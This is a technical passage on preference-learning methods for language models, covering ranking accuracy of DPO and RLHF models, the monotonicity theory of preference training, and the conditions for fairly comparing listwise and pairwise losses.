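RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO all try to make better responses more probable than worse ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often preference-trained models meet that goal. Their metric, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It uses the model's own probabilities rather than DPO's score s because the model generates text from those probabilities.

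Of the six pairs among candidates A to D, raw log-probability orders three correctly, log-probability per token orders five, and s orders four.

Chen and colleagues tested four released 7B models, two trained with DPO and two with RLHF, on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The ideal figures are the accuracies that perfect training would reach. They depend on β, so the table shows the median over a range of β values.

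| Model | Accuracy, per token | Ideal | Accuracy, raw | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B (RLHF) | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The raw figures fall below 50% partly because people often prefer the longer response, which tends to have the lower total probability.

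The ideal comes from the solution of the RLHF objective. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of log(α/(1 − α)), and the perfectly trained model π* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reference model assigns D a log-probability 4 higher than A's. If 80% of raters prefer A and β = 0.5, perfect training shifts the log-ratio toward A by 2 log 4, or about 2.8, so D remains more probable. If 90% prefer A, the shift is about 4.4 and A becomes more probable. Even a perfectly trained DPO model can therefore rank some pairs wrongly, because the objective also keeps it close to the reference model.

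The gap of 19 to 59 points between actual and ideal accuracy overstates how badly the training algorithms fail. This is because the ideal model is given the share of raters who prefer each response in the test pairs, while a real model has to generalise from other data.

A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the order on the training pairs themselves. Let c be the rejected response's lead under the reference model. DPO ranks the pair correctly only once its loss has fallen to

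$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For A and D, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.13. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, so DPO has made progress on the pair but has not reversed its order. With c = 40 and β = 0.1, the threshold would be 0.018.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, three times each. When the validation loss was lowest in the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The training loss fell mainly because the model increased the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch on UltraFeedback, where almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model ordered correctly by s were in the wrong order by log-probability per token.

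Ranking losses are better suited to this measure because they act directly on the model's probabilities. RRHF raised Alpaca's per-token accuracy on Anthropic's data from 45% to 62%. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better text. Chen and colleagues tracked the Pythia model's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, on 500 prompts from the training set. Accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. They saw the same pattern when they varied the weight of the reference model in DPO's loss, with the two measures moving together when that weight was high and the model stayed close to its starting point. They suspect that widening the probability gaps further damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

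Meng and colleagues observed much the same with SimPO, which ranks responses by log-probability per token. Increasing the margin γ kept improving accuracy on held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. SimPO has no term for distance from the reference model, so the decline is not specific to DPO.

Chen and colleagues used one dataset for their own training runs, and they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. Their results mean that a ranking method has to do more than get the order right.

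### When "y over z" makes y more likely

Training on a preference for y over z often doesn't make y more probable. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared the scores before and after each gradient step. The preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected one's sometimes rose.

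They proved that a weaker property, local pairwise monotonicity, does hold. Suppose the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, and the developer adds one comparison, y over z, with a tiny weight ε and retrains to the nearby minimum. For DPO, the gap between the scores changes by approximately

$$\Delta(s_y-s_z)\approx\varepsilon\,\sigma(s_z-s_y)\;g^{\top}H^{-1}g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta s_y-\nabla_\theta s_z$$

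Here g is the gradient of the gap, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, H is positive definite. If g is nonzero, g⊤H⁻¹g is then positive, as is every other factor, so the gap grows.

This does not determine whether s_y rises or falls. In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradients of s_y and s_z might be (1, 0) and (2, 1). A training step that widens the gap s_y − s_z then moves the parameters along the difference between the gradients, (−1, −1). Per unit of step size, s_y falls by 1 and s_z by 3, so the gap grows by 2 even though both scores fall. This can happen when the two responses share much of their wording, because a parameter change that lowers one score then tends to lower the other.

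For one gradient step, s_y rises if its gradient has a positive inner product with g. For retraining to the nearby minimum, Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Roughly, pushing up any one response must raise its own score at least as much as any other response's score. They consider this very unlikely to hold for a language model, because the condition covers every possible response and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. The probability of y is certain to rise if its score rises relative to every other response's, not just z's. They proved that this happens if each response has its own separate parameter, but such a model could not generalise from one response to another.

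The theorem also doesn't cover some losses. SLiC's hinge loss has a kink at the margin, which violates the proof's smoothness assumption, and an added comparison has no effect on training once the score gap exceeds the margin. IPO, the squared variant of DPO, pulls the gap towards a fixed value, so an added comparison can shrink a gap that exceeds that value. The framework also requires losses to depend only on score differences, which excludes the full losses of RRHF and SLiC-HF because they include likelihood terms.

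Bareilles and colleagues treat only pairs. The same calculation for an added Plackett–Luce term guarantees only that the loss on the whole list falls. The gap between two particular candidates can still shrink if the other gaps widen enough. So neither kind of loss ensures by itself that good responses become likely. That also requires something like a likelihood term or the absolute targets in NCA.

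### Conditions for a fair comparison

A test of whether listwise training beats pairwise training should hold several things fixed, the simplest being the set of candidate responses. RSO and later work found that the source of these responses can matter more than the loss.

Both methods should also use the same comparisons from each list. Wu and colleagues note that the Plackett–Luce loss on three or more responses uses strictly more information than any single pair from the same list. A test against DPO on one pair per list therefore measures the effect of the extra responses as well as the effect of the loss, so the fair baseline is DPO on all pairs.

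Labelling cost depends on how the labels are made:

| Responses per prompt | Comparisons, all pairs | Comparisons, knockout tournament | Scores from a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 8 |

Comparing every pair in a list of eight responses takes 28 comparisons, enough to label one pair for each of 28 prompts. Scoring the list with a reward model takes eight scores, enough for only four prompts with two responses each. Lists therefore need relatively little labeling when a reward model scores each response, but much more when people or a pairwise judge must compare all pairs.

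Memory per prompt also grows with the list. A listwise term depends on all K scores together, so a straightforward implementation keeps the intermediate results for K responses in memory at once, instead of two. A trainer can avoid this by computing all the scores first and then processing the responses one at a time, but this takes extra computation. The reference model matters less. Dropping it cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% in Meng and colleagues' measurements, and DPO can also save that memory by computing the reference probabilities beforehand.

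Adjusting for response length can reverse a result. On Mistral instruct, CPO's answers were on average 80% longer than DPO's. CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO, 28.8% to 24.9%, but a lower one after adjustment for length, 23.8% to 26.8%.

The judge should be independent of the model that labelled the training pairs. AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is only partly independent of UltraFeedback's ratings, because GPT-4 produced them. PairRM and ArmoRM were trained partly on the same ratings, so using them to label new pairs reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

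The next table applies these conditions to five comparisons by researchers who had not proposed the loss they were testing. Three of the studies introduced methods of their own, namely PPA, DRPO and POLPO.

| Comparison | Model size | Same candidates | DPO on all pairs | Length | Judge independent of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues: RRHF and SLiC-HF | 7B and 8B | Yes, two per prompt | Only one pair exists | Adjusted | Partly |
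| PPA study: Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ | 7B and 8B | Yes, eight per prompt | Yes | Not adjusted | Partly |
| DRPO study: LiPO-λ | 7B | Probably not | Probably not | Adjusted on AlpacaEval 2 | Partly |
| Wu and colleagues: Plackett–Luce | 8B | Same lists | No | Not relevant | No judge, held-out rankings |
| POLPO study: GraphDPO | 0.6B to 4B | Each model's own samples | Yes, all known pairs | Not relevant | Automatic checks |

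The gap between DPO and the listwise methods seems to depend heavily on which pairs DPO trains on. LiPO-λ beat DPO by 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the DRPO study, where DPO probably trained on one pair per prompt. In the PPA study, where DPO trained on all pairs, LiPO-λ led by at most 2.5 points and the Plackett–Luce loss by at most 1.1. In the POLPO study, GraphDPO finished within 1.6 points of pairwise DPO in every test, ahead in two and behind in two.

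None of the five comparisons gave pairwise DPO more prompts to match the labelling budget or the memory per prompt of the longer lists.
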